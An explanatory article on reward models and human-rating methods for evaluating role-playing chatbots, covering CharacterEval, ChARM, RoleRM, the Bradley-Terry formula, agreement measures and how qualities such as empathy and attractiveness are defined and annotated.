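# Reward models trained on human ratings to score attractiveness, empathy and other subjective qualities of role-play

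## Role-playing chatbots and the models that score them

A role-playing agent is a language model instructed to converse as a particular character, such as a figure from a novel, a historical person or a companion invented by the user. People use these agents mostly for entertainment and company, so developers want to know whether a character is engaging, sounds human and responds to the other person's feelings. These qualities can't be checked against correct answers, so researchers collect people's judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then use its scores to compare chatbots or train new ones.

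### What the agent receives and produces

*CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese test set for role-playing agents, defines the task formally. The agent receives a character profile $P$ and the dialogue so far, $C_n = [q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \ldots, q_n]$, and must produce the next reply, $r_n$. Each $q$ is a turn by the other speaker, and each $r$ is a reply by the character. The profiles read like encyclopedia entries. The one for an innkeeper called Tong Xiangyu lists her age, occupation, ambition to turn the inn into a chain, life history and a typical quotation. Each dialogue also comes with a sentence or two setting the scene. The reply contains the character's words and, in brackets, their actions, facial expressions and tone of voice.

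Take an invented character, Mara Venn. Her profile describes a lighthouse keeper of 58 on a northern island, curt, impatient with fuss and kinder than she sounds. The scene is a stormy evening, and a stranded traveller has just knocked at her door. The traveller explains that the last ferry has gone and that their sister is getting married on the mainland in the morning. Here are three replies that a chatbot might give as Mara:

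- Reply A: "(sets a second cup on the table) Sit. First boat goes at six, and no bride was ever on time."
- Reply B: "I'm so sorry to hear that. Missing a family event can be very stressful. Would you like to talk about how you feel?"
- Reply C: "(without looking up) Ferries leave. That's what they're for."

Most readers would probably pick A, but the order of B and C is much less clear. B attends to the traveller's feelings but could come from any helpline, while C sounds like Mara but offers the traveller nothing. Which one a reader ranks higher will depend on whether they came for comfort or for the character, and neither ranking is wrong.

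### Why quality is hard to measure

Judging a reply in character means weighing narrative coherence, emotional tone and engagement against each other, and none of these has an objective ground truth, according to *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025). Helpfulness, the usual standard for assistants, does not solve this problem. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent that plays the user's enemy and becomes less convincing as it becomes more helpful. Even people who know the source material can struggle to pick the best reply. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models continue a conversation between two characters from the manga *Naruto* in different ways.

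An old shortcut is to compare a reply with a reference text, such as the line that the novelist or scriptwriter actually wrote. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that the two texts share. This works tolerably when most good answers resemble each other, but in conversation they often don't. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a movie. In the reference reply, the other speaker refuses and proposes something active. A chatbot's reply of "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is also reasonable, but its BLEU score is 0. Liu and colleagues also compared BLEU and similar measures with human judgements, and found weak agreement on Twitter conversations and none on technical-support chats.

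The same would happen with Mara's replies. If reply A were the reference, a good alternative such as "(hands over a towel) You'll sleep by the stove. I wake at five anyway" would share few words with it beyond "a" and "at".

Other reference-based measures use probabilities instead of finished text. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chatbot is to produce the reference reply, and a variant compares its perplexity on a good reply with its perplexity on a bad one. Chen and colleagues consider that variant the only reference-based measure that assesses role-play accurately. But it needs a carefully built set of good and bad replies, and it doesn't examine the text the chatbot would actually send.

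Chen and colleagues describe human evaluation as the most important method in industry, perhaps the only reliable one, since only a person can report what the conversation is like for a person. But it takes a lot of work. The test portion of CharacterEval has 4,564 examples, so comparing ten chatbots on it produces 45,640 replies. At one minute each, these would take about 760 hours to rate, even with only one rater per reply and one overall score. Every new chatbot adds another 4,564 replies. A research team can't simply reuse another's ratings, because a new panel may be harsher or may know the characters less well, so each team has to rate the older chatbots again alongside its own. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) similarly describes human evaluation as costly, subjective and hard to repeat.

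### A model in place of the raters

A reward model stands in for a panel of human raters. People judge a few thousand replies, and the model learns to predict their judgements, so it can then score any number of new replies quickly. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. The rules of a game supply that reward, but conversation has no equivalent, so developers have to learn the reward from human judgements, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

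Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes, the model reads the context and the reply and represents them internally as a long list of numbers. Normally, a final layer uses this list to predict the next word. Developers add a small layer that turns the list into a single score. For role-play, the context has to include the character, since reply C might be excellent from Mara and dreadful from a kindly nurse. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), built for Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, take as input the developer's standing instructions, the character's instructions, the conversation history and the reply.

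Researchers use the scores to rank chatbots and to train them. To rank chatbots, they run each one on the same set of contexts, score all the replies and compare the averages. They can also report a win rate, which is the share of contexts in which the new chatbot's reply scores higher than the old one's. To train a chatbot, a developer can generate several replies to each context and train the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring one, or can use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nie and colleagues do all of these things. Rankings are less reliable when the same scorer was used in training, because a chatbot that has trained on the scorer's quirks will score well. Nie and colleagues partly guard against this by calculating win rates with a second preference model as well as the one that guided training.

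Instead of training a reward model, a researcher can automate the panel by instructing a general language model to score the replies. A model used this way is called a prompted judge, and it is the natural alternative to compare a reward model with.

### Ratings and pairs

One of the two forms of human judgement is the absolute rating, a score for one reply on a fixed scale. For CharacterEval, Tu and colleagues recruited 12 annotators to score replies on a five-point scale, separately for qualities such as human-likeness and empathy. The scale can also use words, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for which six experts assigned quality levels to replies in role-play dialogues.

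A preference pair consists of two replies to the same context and a label showing which one people preferred. If raters choose A over B as Mara's reply, that makes one pair. A ranking of several replies can also be split into pairs, so a ranking of five gives up to ten.

Ratings convert easily into pairs. If reply A got a 5 and reply B a 2, A is the preferred reply. The conversion discards the size of the gap, and Lambert notes that most developers accept this loss, although some use the difference of 3 as a margin in training. Whether the gap is worth keeping depends on how much raters agree about it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes two annotators who label the same pair of replies, one as good and normal, the other as good and bad. They agree on which reply is better but not by how much, and a pair records only the order. Unlike ratings, pairs also don't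 show whether both replies were any good.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

A model can learn from ratings directly, by predicting the number. Pairs need an extra step, because the raters never supplied a number for either reply. Nearly all the work on role-play uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, which also suits sports results. It turns two scores into a probability:

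$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 82% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts that people will prefer A 50% of the time.

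Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply people preferred. If they preferred A, the penalty is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20. If they preferred B, it is $-\log 0.18$, about 1.70. The penalty is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, and the model changes most in response to confident mistakes.

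The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself and does not correspond to a point on a five-point scale. Both replies in a pair also answer the same context, so the pairs do not determine how a score for Mara in the storm compares with a score for another character in another scene. Average scores can be compared safely only when every chatbot has answered the same contexts.

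The formula also gives each reply a single score, which can't distinguish a split in taste from shared indifference. If half the raters prefer the sympathetic reply B and half prefer the gruff reply C, the best fit gives B and C equal scores. Two replies that everybody found equally dull would also get equal scores. The distinction matters more for role-play than for arithmetic.

### Checking the scores against people

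Two measures of agreement recur throughout this work. Pearson correlation suits absolute ratings. It runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. With $h$ for the human ratings, $m$ for the model's scores and bars for averages, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

If people rate four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, the correlation between the ratings and the scores is about 0.90. It would still be 0.90 if the model's scores all doubled or all fell by 10, so correlation can't show whether a reward model is too harsh or too generous overall. It can also make a reward model look better than it is. When the replies come from some very good and some very bad chatbots, a reward model can achieve a high correlation just by telling the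 good chatbots from the bad ones, even if it is very bad at choosing between two decent replies.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score, tests that choice directly. Ding and colleagues build each test item from two dialogues that are identical except for the final reply, and they count ties as errors. Guessing gives 50%. If the four replies above all answered the same context, they would form six pairs, and the model would order five of them as people did, an accuracy of 83%. Its one error would be the pair with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, which pairwise accuracy counts the same as an error with a much larger gap.

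Either measure is of little use on replies that the model was trained on. A large model can memorise which replies people liked, and it can also learn accidental patterns in the training data, such as the better replies being longer. Lambert reports that, for this reason, developers usually train a reward model on each example only once. The proper check is to test the model on data held back from training. Ding and colleagues keep their training and test data strictly separate, and Nie and colleagues do the same with the conversations they use to evaluate new chatbots.

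Choosing what to hold back is harder. New replies from Mara test whether the model has learned to judge Mara, but not whether it can judge a character who never appeared in training. Fang and colleagues warn that role-play varies so much in scene, background and emotion that a reward model may do well on its training data and then fail on unfamiliar scenarios. This is the reason for distinguishing between seen characters, who appear in the training data, and unseen characters, who do not.

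### From CharacterEval to production chatbots

Tu and colleagues posted CharacterEval in January 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference that August. CharacterEval came with CharacterRM, a reward model trained on annotators' ratings, which Wang and colleagues call the first designed specifically for role-playing agents. Also in January 2024, Meta began the series of chatbots that Nie and colleagues later documented, and it opened them to the public that July.

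Comparisons replaced ratings in 2025. In May, Fang and colleagues, some of them at Alibaba's Tongyi Laboratory, released ChARM, which learns from preference pairs; the paper is now titled *Act-Adaptive Margin*. On 3 December, Ding and colleagues, several of them at Tencent, released RoleRM, which learns from human rankings of five replies, and a test set called RoleRMBench. Nie and colleagues published their account of Meta's system in March 2026, when the system had gone through 15 versions.

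## Choosing which qualities to score

Researchers must decide which qualities raters should look for in Mara's replies. A low overall score would not show whether a reply was ungrammatical, out of character or just dull, so most studies divide a good performance into several qualities and ask about each. Studies divide it differently, though they often use the same names for the qualities. The choice matters because a reward model learns only the qualities that researchers chose to score.

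### The twelve qualities in CharacterEval

Tu and colleagues have raters score twelve qualities in three groups. Conversational ability would apply to any chatbot:

- Fluency: the reply is readable and free of obvious grammatical errors.
- Coherency: it stays on the topic.
- Consistency: it doesn't contradict what the character said earlier.

Character consistency concerns what the character knows and how they behave:

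- Knowledge exposure: the reply shows some knowledge, since raters can't check knowledge that never appears.
- Knowledge accuracy: that knowledge matches the profile.
- Knowledge hallucination: the character doesn't answer questions about things they couldn't know.
- Persona behaviour: the actions, expressions and tone in brackets suit the character.
- Persona utterance: the character talks the way they usually talk.

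The third group is attractiveness, which Tu and colleagues include because a chatbot meant to entertain should be sensitive to the user's emotions. It has four parts:

- Human-likeness is the absence of a machine-like manner. Developers design most language models to supply information, and the answers tend to be robotic and emotionless, which puts users off.
- Communication skills are what people often call emotional intelligence, or EQ. People with a high EQ are easier to like, and Tu and colleagues expect the same of chatbots.
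- Expression diversity is variety in both words and actions. The characters come from novels and scripts, where they express themselves in many ways, and the chatbot should match that range.
- Empathy is the ability to express empathy towards the user. Tu and colleagues accept that a role-playing agent isn't mainly a counsellor, but they expect empathy to make it a "more warm and friendly conversational partner".

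CharacterEval also has a thirteenth metric, for which the chatbot fills in a personality questionnaire in character. This metric has an answer key, taken from a website that lists characters' personality types, so it needs no raters or reward model.

Twelve qualities may be too many. *Crab* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) objects that a short conversation can't cover them all and that such fine criteria overlap. Communication skills and empathy overlap, for example, since emotional intelligence normally includes noticing how other people feel. *Crab* uses six qualities instead: language fluency, language relevance, role language, role knowledge, emotional expression and interactive engagement.

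Merging qualities can also hide differences between chatbots, because a chatbot can score high on one quality and low on another. Tu and colleagues used CharacterRM to score 15 chatbots. GPT-4 has the highest score for communication skills (3.18) but the fourth lowest for human-likeness (3.14). BC-NPC-Turbo, a Chinese model built for role-play, has the highest score for human-likeness (3.84) but a low one for communication skills (2.64). Their averages for attractiveness are 2.87 and 2.95, so anybody who saw only the averages would think the two chatbots were much alike.

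### Five meanings of "attractiveness"

Fang and colleagues use only two qualities for ChARM and train a separate reward model for each. Knowledge consistency is how well a reply fits the character's identity and background. Attractiveness covers emotional expression, style and interactivity. To create examples of less attractive replies, they delete the actions, tone and expressions from existing ones. In one example, the robot cat Doraemon refuses a request in the same words as in the original reply but no longer stomps angrily. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their two qualities leave out emotional perception, so attractiveness is more about the feelings a character shows than those it notices.

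RoleRMBench has seven tasks: narrative (introducing a story, moving it forward and working in the user's ideas), scene transition, role consistency, instruction following, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness. Ding and colleagues define attractiveness as holding the user's interest through expressive language, tension and emotional richness. A villain's threat could score very well under that definition. Empathy has no task of its own, but the instructions to raters include it as one quality of the best reply.

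Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CharacterBench*, a test set in Chinese and English, don't use the word at all. They have eleven dimensions under six headings:

- Memory: remembering the conversation.
- Knowledge: getting facts right, and not knowing things from outside the character's world.
- Persona: matching the profile in attributes and in behaviour.
- Emotion: handling the character's own feelings, and responding to the user's.
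- Morality: staying decent when the user is provocative, and when the profile itself is immoral.
- Believability: human-likeness and engagement.

Engagement is the quality closest to attractiveness. On its five-point scale, a generic reply gets 3, a reply that is either lively or visibly in character gets 4, and a reply that is both gets 5. A reply counts as lively if it is witty or takes the conversation in a new direction.

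| Study | Name of the quality | What it covers | Where empathy belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Attractiveness | Human-likeness, communication skills, expression diversity, empathy | One of the four parts |
| Fang and colleagues | Attractiveness | Emotional expression, style, interactivity | Emotional perception left out |
| Ding and colleagues | Attractiveness | Expressive language, tension, emotional richness | No separate task |
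| He and colleagues | Role attractiveness | Emotional expression, interactive engagement | Part of emotional expression |
| Zhou and colleagues | Engagement | Liveliness and fit with the profile | A separate dimension |

The meaning of human-likeness also varies between papers. Tu and colleagues use it to mean not sounding like a machine. Zhou and colleagues give a reply 3 out of 5 if it only sounds human, 4 if its words also reflect the character, and 5 if its gestures and expressions do too. Reply B, the helpline answer, could therefore get a decent score from Tu's raters but no more than 3 from Zhou's.

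### Scoring only what the scene can show

Many scenes give a character no chance to show a particular quality. If the traveller asks Mara what time she lights the lamp, her answer may reveal what she knows but probably not how she treats somebody in distress. Tu and colleagues therefore use sparse scoring, in which each example has its own subset of the twelve metrics and raters score the replies only on that subset.

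With sparse scoring, raters don't have to invent an empathy score for an answer about a lamp. If they had to, many would presumably choose a 3, and a reward model trained on thousands of such scores would learn that an answer with no emotional content shows average empathy. Sparse scoring is also less work, and Tu and colleagues say that it shows the differences between the chatbots more clearly.

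Scoring only some metrics for each scene leaves fewer scores per metric. If each of the 4,564 test examples had four metrics, the average metric would have about 1,520 examples. The scores for empathy and for knowledge also come from different scenes, so a chatbot may look better at one than the other because the scenes for that metric were easier. The choice of metrics also depends on what people expect from the scene. Suppose the annotators pick only knowledge metrics for the lamp question, and the chatbot answers correctly but adds a gratuitous insult. The answer will have no empathy score to reflect the insult. Someone also has to choose metrics for every new scene, because CharacterRM must be given the metric to score.

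He and colleagues instead score every dialogue on every quality. On their scale of 0 to 3, a dialogue gets a 1 if it largely fails on a quality or doesn't address it at all. This leaves no gaps in the data, but a 1 for emotional expression could mean either that the character brushed off a grieving user or that the conversation didn't call for emotion.

Zhou and colleagues call a quality dense if every reply shows it, as with human-likeness, and sparse if only some replies do. To score a sparse quality, they end the dialogue with a question that brings it out. In a test of knowledge boundaries, for instance, a user asks Dayu, a flood engineer of ancient China's Xia dynasty, whether he uses computer graphics to design dikes. He replies that his era had no such devices as computers. This reply gets the lowest score because he shouldn't know that a computer is a device.

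To test empathy, a language model finds a passage where the user expressed a feeling and writes a question about it that doesn't name the feeling. In one dialogue, a user tells a talking tree about seeing a dead kitten on the road, and later asks how the tree thinks they felt. The tree gets full marks for answering that the user must have been very sad, since every life is precious. Questions like this make almost every example usable, but they test whether a character can identify a feeling when asked. Mara's traveller never asks, so a chatbot could do well on these questions and still miss the disappointment in a remark about a ferry.

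### Cold and cruel characters

Tu and colleagues' definition of empathy makes no exception for characters who aren't warm or friendly. Suppose a rater gives reply B, the helpline answer, 5 for empathy and 1 for persona utterance, and gives reply C, the curt one, 1 for empathy and 5 for persona utterance. Both replies average 3, so the average doesn't show that they fail in opposite ways.

Mara's profile describes her as kinder than she sounds, so Reply A, in which she sets out a second cup and mentions the six o'clock boat, can score well on both empathy and fidelity. Other characters have no hidden kindness. Count Varga, also invented, is a blackmailer who enjoys other people's distress. When a victim begs him not to write to her brother because the news would break his heart, Varga answers, "(seals the envelope) Your brother will recover. You are the one who couldn't bear to be seen." Any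 reply that comforted her would be a worse portrayal of Varga, so a chatbot playing him can't get top marks for both qualities.

Zhou and colleagues address a related conflict between safety and staying in character. For the dimension they call morality robustness, they write immoral traits into the profile and count a reply as good only if it is safe, whatever the character would have said. Ding and colleagues want the chatbot to avoid unsafe content while staying in character. A refusal can often do both, since Varga can be thoroughly unpleasant while refusing to explain how to make a poison. It is harder for Varga to comfort a user while staying in character, because the unpleasantness itself would make the reply less comforting.

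Test results show some signs of the conflict. Fang and colleagues report that general-purpose models often beat specialised role-playing models on empathy in RoleplayEval, their own test set. They suggest that general models were trained on more good conversations, while developers of role-playing models concentrate on persona. Another possible reason is that general models are trained to be considerate to everyone, which helps on an empathy scale even when it doesn't suit the character. The evidence for the gap is modest. In Chinese, GPT-4o scores 4.11 for empathy and the role-playing model Doubao-Pro-Character scores 4.06. The gap in English is much larger, 4.18 against 3.65, but there Doubao scores lower on five of the six qualities.

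Comparing the same chatbot before and after training is more informative. Fang and colleagues used ChARM's scores to train a chatbot with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They describe improvements in every dimension, but their table shows that empathy slipped from 4.10 to 4.05 in Chinese and from 4.04 to 4.00 in English, while the other five qualities in RoleplayEval rose in both languages. With a smaller chatbot, empathy stayed at 4.00 in Chinese and fell from 3.90 to 3.65 in English, where everything else rose. Becoming more faithful to the characters may have made the chatbots less warm. A simpler explanation is that ChARM's two qualities don't include noticing the user's feelings, so training didn't reward it. The larger chatbot's drops are also small enough to be chance, since RoleplayEval has 400 examples per language, or about 67 per quality if they are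 evenly spread.

RoleRMBench can't show how a judge would handle the conflict, because Ding and colleagues keep a preference pair only if the better reply wins on at least one quality and loses on none. They would drop the pair of replies B and C, since B is more attentive and C is more in character. This rule makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where judgement is hardest. The rankings that Ding and colleagues use to train RoleRM include such cases, but the raters go by overall impression, without writing down how much fidelity they will give up for a little warmth.

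### Recognising, sharing and caring

"Empathy" covers several things that psychologists usually separate: recognising what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and being concerned and wanting to help. Varga recognises his victim's shame precisely but neither shares it nor cares, while a clumsy friend might care a great deal and completely misread the feeling.

Tu and colleagues' wording, with its warm and friendly partner, is mostly about expressed concern. So is the definition in RoleplayEval, which Fang and colleagues connect with emotional support. The four-point scale of Zhou and colleagues comes closest to separating the parts:

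- 1 point: the reply gets the user's feeling wrong.
- 2 points: it doesn't identify the feeling.
- 3 points: it identifies the feeling but doesn't resonate with the user emotionally.
- 4 points: it identifies the feeling and responds to it perfectly.

Recognition separates a score of 2 from a score of 3. The last step combines sharing and concern, since the scale mentions resonance and the definition of the dimension mentions soothing the user. A rater can only judge signs of either in the text, and the feelings belong to a fictional character.

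On this scale, a warm reply scores badly if it misreads the other character's feelings. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Fang Siming, an assassin known for arrogance and ruthlessness, who is talking to a woman he loves. She asks how he thinks she felt when they discussed finding a way forward together. With a tender look, he says she must have been frightened and helpless, and promises to always protect her. She had actually been determined and optimistic, so the reply gets the lowest score.

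But the scale doesn't include the character's profile. Varga's remark would probably get 3, and he could get 4 only by acting out of character. Zhou and colleagues do consider the profile when they score how a character handles its own emotions, giving 3 to a correct answer and 4 to one that also fits the character perfectly. They could have applied the same rule to the user's emotions.

Scoring recognition of feelings separately from concern would remove much of the conflict with fidelity to the character. Cruel characters can be very perceptive, and the best ones usually are, so recognizing feelings accurately rarely makes their portrayal less faithful. It would do so only for oblivious and self-absorbed characters. Concern would still conflict with cruelty, but a low concern score would have a clear meaning.

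### Ways to handle the conflict

One option is to judge empathy as the character would express it. To score emotional expression, He and colleagues' raters consider whether the emotions, emotional intelligence and empathy suit the role's traits. (Their reward model is also called RoleRM, but it is unrelated to Ding and colleagues' model.) This works well for Mara, whose second cup counts for as much as a nurse's kind words. But if a suitably heartless reply from Varga earns full marks, the score measures fidelity a second time, and a company can't use it to find out whether lonely users receive any kindness.

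Another option is to keep the scores separate, as Tu and colleagues do, and let whoever uses them decide how much each one matters. They could then weight the scores differently for a companion app and a murder mystery. But anyone who needs a single number to rank or train chatbots still has to choose weights, and even a plain average is a choice of weights. Fang and colleagues calculate an overall CharacterEval score by averaging the three groups equally. If each group score is also a plain average, as in Tu and colleagues' results, empathy makes up one twelfth of the total and persona utterance, the character's way of speaking, makes up one fifteenth, simply because empathy's group has four scores and the other has five.

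A third approach is to write criteria for each example, which is how RoleplayEval works. Annotators write a user's line to suit the character and the quality under test, and a list of criteria goes with it. GPT-4o, acting as a prompted judge, then scores the reply from 1 to 5. In the example that Fang and colleagues print, Tyrion Lannister from *Game of Thrones* teases Daenerys Targaryen about her many titles and asks how she plans to take the Iron Throne. The quality is diversity, and there are seven criteria. Her reply should:

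- use several forms of expression, such as rhetorical questions and metaphors
- show confidence and determination through its tone
- contain specific plans
- reflect her desire for power and her sense of who she is
- use words connected with dragons, fire or her family
- describe gestures or facial expressions
- sound like a ruler but also like an approachable ally

At least four of these are specific to Daenerys, so a score for diversity is partly a score for fidelity.

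The same could be done for empathy. The criteria for Mara might be that she notices the traveller is worried about the wedding, offers practical help and doesn't talk like a counsellor. Reply A meets all three, B fails at least two, and C offers no help and ignores the wedding. For Varga, the criteria might be that he identifies the shame and uses it.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of guidance helps a judge. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict their raters' scores and normally gave it the relevant information for each sparse quality. For empathy, this was the passage in question and the feeling it expresses. When they trained the model without this information, its correlation with human scores for empathy fell from 0.65 to 0.35 in Chinese and from 0.62 to 0.41 in English. The change was much smaller for human-likeness, which had no such information to remove. However,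 the test concerns one known fact per example, while a list of what Mara ought to do is more a matter of opinion.

Individual criteria also make scores harder to combine. A chatbot with a high average follows its criteria well, but it might be comforting as Mara and vicious as Varga, so the average wouldn't show how kind it is. Long lists of criteria may also favour long replies, which have room to meet more of them. Somebody also has to write the criteria. Fang and colleagues wrote them for 400 examples in Chinese and translated the results into English, which is manageable for a test set but not for a service whose users invent new characters every day.

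## Collecting human judgements

Once researchers have chosen which qualities to score, they give raters instructions for judging replies. The reward model learns from the raters' judgements, including any quirks that come from the instructions. If raters have to mark down long replies, for example, the model will probably learn to do the same.

### Rating replies one at a time

Eight men and four women aged 18 to 26 rated replies for CharacterEval. Tu and colleagues divided them into two groups and gave them annotated examples to guide their scoring. For each metric, a rater read the character's profile, the dialogue and the reply, then gave a score from 1 to 5. Every reply received two scores on each metric selected for it. If the scores differed, the raters who gave them discussed the reply until they agreed.

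Suppose two raters score reply A, in which Mara sets out a second cup and mentions the six o'clock boat. One gives it 4 for empathy because she offers shelter and useful news, while the other gives it 2 because she says nothing sympathetic. After discussion they might settle on 3, or one might persuade the other, but CharacterRM learns only from the final score.

Other researchers define each point on the scale in words. Tang, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Role-playing Systems through Aggressive Queries*, tested chatbots with questions that contain a hidden falsehood, such as a user sending regards to Harry Potter's dead parents. Three annotators scored the replies for how well they matched the character's facts, personality, values, background and self-awareness (whether the character knows who it is and doesn't call itself an AI). The scale for personality runs as follows:

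- 1: the replies don't reflect the character's personality at all.
- 2: they reflect it occasionally.
- 3: they generally reflect it, with some deviations.
- 4: they reflect it consistently, with only minor deviations.
- 5: they capture it perfectly, including the way the character speaks and reacts.

These definitions help, but they leave a lot to the rater's judgement. One rater may see "some deviations" where another sees "minor deviations". Words such as "occasionally" and "consistently" also suit a whole conversation better than a single reply.

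### Ranking five replies

Ding and colleagues asked trained annotators to rank replies in about 35,000 conversations for RoleRM. The annotators read the character profile first, then the dialogue, the user's latest message and five possible replies. They picked the best and worst replies, then compared the other three to complete the ranking.

A reply could be the worst if it had any one of eight faults:

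- contradicting the earlier conversation or its emotional tone
- confusing or forgetting the character's identity
- repeatedly ignoring what the user wants
- acting out of character for no reason in the story
- bringing the conversation to a halt
- repeating earlier content
- containing errors of logic, time or place
- using many words to say very little

The best reply had to avoid these faults and do most of five things: show emotional intelligence and empathy, move the story forward, reveal the character's personality, encourage the user to continue, and understand what the user meant. Replies of more than about 80 words lost marks if they were wordy or redundant.

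In Mara's scene, a rater might compare five replies: A, B, C, one in which she hands over a towel and offers a place by the stove, and one in which she lectures the traveller for 150 words on the history of the lighthouse. Reply A, with the cup, and the towel reply are obvious candidates for best. Any of the other three could be the worst. Reply B, the helpline answer, is out of character for Mara; reply C leaves the traveller with nothing to say; and the lecture doesn't address the traveller's problem. The guidelines treat errors of logic and contradictions as especially serious, but they don't rank the other faults, so one rater might put B last and another C.

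Some of the rules are choices the researchers made for the raters. When all five replies are mediocre, raters have to choose the one most likely to keep the conversation going. This is reasonable for a companion app, but a convincing Mara might well want to end a conversation. The length penalty should help prevent a reward model from learning that longer is better, but a reader who enjoys long, descriptive replies might disagree with it. RoleRM therefore learns a mixture of the raters' preferences and those written into their guidelines.

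### Labelling pairs

Experts labelled 4,600 preference pairs for attractiveness and 4,873 for knowledge consistency to train the first versions of ChARM. Fang and colleagues describe choosing between two replies as slow and hard to scale. The labeller has to consider fluency, coherence and fidelity to the character, often after reading a long conversation. Dialogues in their preference dataset average about 13 turns.

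The experts labelled the pairs in Chinese. After training the Chinese reward models, Fang and colleagues translated the data to train English versions, so the English labels record what the experts thought of the Chinese replies. Reusing these labels is probably fine for factual mistakes, such as giving a character the wrong job. It is riskier for attractiveness, because a joke or a gruff turn of phrase may lose its charm in translation.

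Fang and colleagues also used comparisons to check the chatbot they had trained with ChARM. Using 200 test samples, five people compared its replies with those of three other chatbots and recorded each result as a win, tie or loss. Allowing ties lets raters report that two replies are equally good, which a strict ranking does not.

### Who does the judging

Tu and colleagues used characters from existing novels and scripts, partly because people find it hard to judge characters they don't already know. Familiarity makes the ratings better informed, but many users talk to characters they have invented themselves. A rater judging Mara would have only her profile, and might imagine a different person from the one her creator had in mind.

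The raters may also differ from the users. CharacterEval's raters were all 26 or younger. RoleRMBench's three labellers all had at least a master's degree in natural language processing. These labellers may notice machine-like phrasing that most users would miss, or care less about plot twists than most users do. Neither study compares its raters' judgements with those of a broader group, so the size of any difference is unknown.

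Some reward models for role-play are trained without human ratings. *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) describes one called CharacterRM, which is unrelated to the model of the same name from CharacterEval. The researchers had GPT-4 score characters' behaviour in 100 scenes and trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores. Three experts who knew the source stories also rated the behaviour, but only to check the automatic scores. Across all seven qualities together, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.688, and the smaller model's at 0.610. Collecting scores this way is cheap, but the model learns GPT-4's opinions of characters, including any that people don't share.

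### Ratings compared with rankings

Raters often use the same scale differently. Suppose one rater gives three of Mara's replies 5, 4 and 3, while a stricter rater gives them 4, 3 and 2. They agree on the order and the gaps, but every score differs, so under CharacterEval's procedure they would have to discuss all three replies. If they ranked the replies instead, their rankings would be identical.

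One person's use of the scale can also drift. After fifty dull replies, a decent one may look like a 5. If a team rates one chatbot's replies on Monday and another's on Friday, drift can look like a difference in quality between the chatbots. Mixing the replies in random order reduces this problem. Ranking mostly avoids it, because the rater sees the five replies together and any change in mood affects them all.

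Ranking replies takes more effort than it appears to, because five replies form ten pairs and the rater has to be able to justify the order of each. Choosing the best and worst replies settles seven of these pairs, because four include the best reply and three others include the worst. The remaining three pairs are among the middle replies, which usually differ least. Ding and colleagues found that even experienced annotators had difficulty producing a full ranking. To recheck uncertain cases, several experts together confirmed only the best and worst replies, and discarded any set they couldn't decide. RoleRM improved when the researchers added the rechecked data to its training set.

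A five-point scale produces many ties, since many decent replies will get a 3 or a 4, and a tie doesn't help a model choose between two replies. A strict ranking forces the rater to put one reply first even when two are equally good, and the reward model learns that arbitrary choice as a real preference. Allowing ties in the ranking and excluding those pairs from the training data would avoid this, but it would shrink the dataset.

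Rankings, like pairwise comparisons, don't show whether any of the replies were good. A company could learn that its new chatbot beats the old one without learning that both are bad. Researchers could recover some of this information by also asking raters to score the best reply in each set.

Ding and colleagues chose rankings because they expect explicit scores to be noisier in subjective work, especially when raters have to score several qualities separately. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by collecting both kinds of judgement on the same replies. Their training experiments compare ways of turning rankings into pairs. For now, rankings seem most useful for choosing between replies, and ratings for finding out whether a reply is good enough or what is wrong with it.

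### Selecting pairs for a test set

Test data needs more reliable labels than training data, because a wrong test label marks a judge's correct answer as an error. For RoleRMBench, Ding and colleagues collected dialogues from existing role-play datasets. Where a dataset had no preference pairs, they generated alternative replies with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. They then used the same model to remove pairs that didn't fit the task, such as a scene-transition pair in which the scene never changed. The three annotators examined the remaining pairs, identified the quality in which the better reply was stronger, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

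Ding and colleagues show how this worked for an initial pool of 1,000 pairs:

| Stage | Pairs left | Share of the original pool |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pool | 1,000 | 100% |
| After the machine filter | 713 | 71% |
| After human filtering | 172 | 17% |

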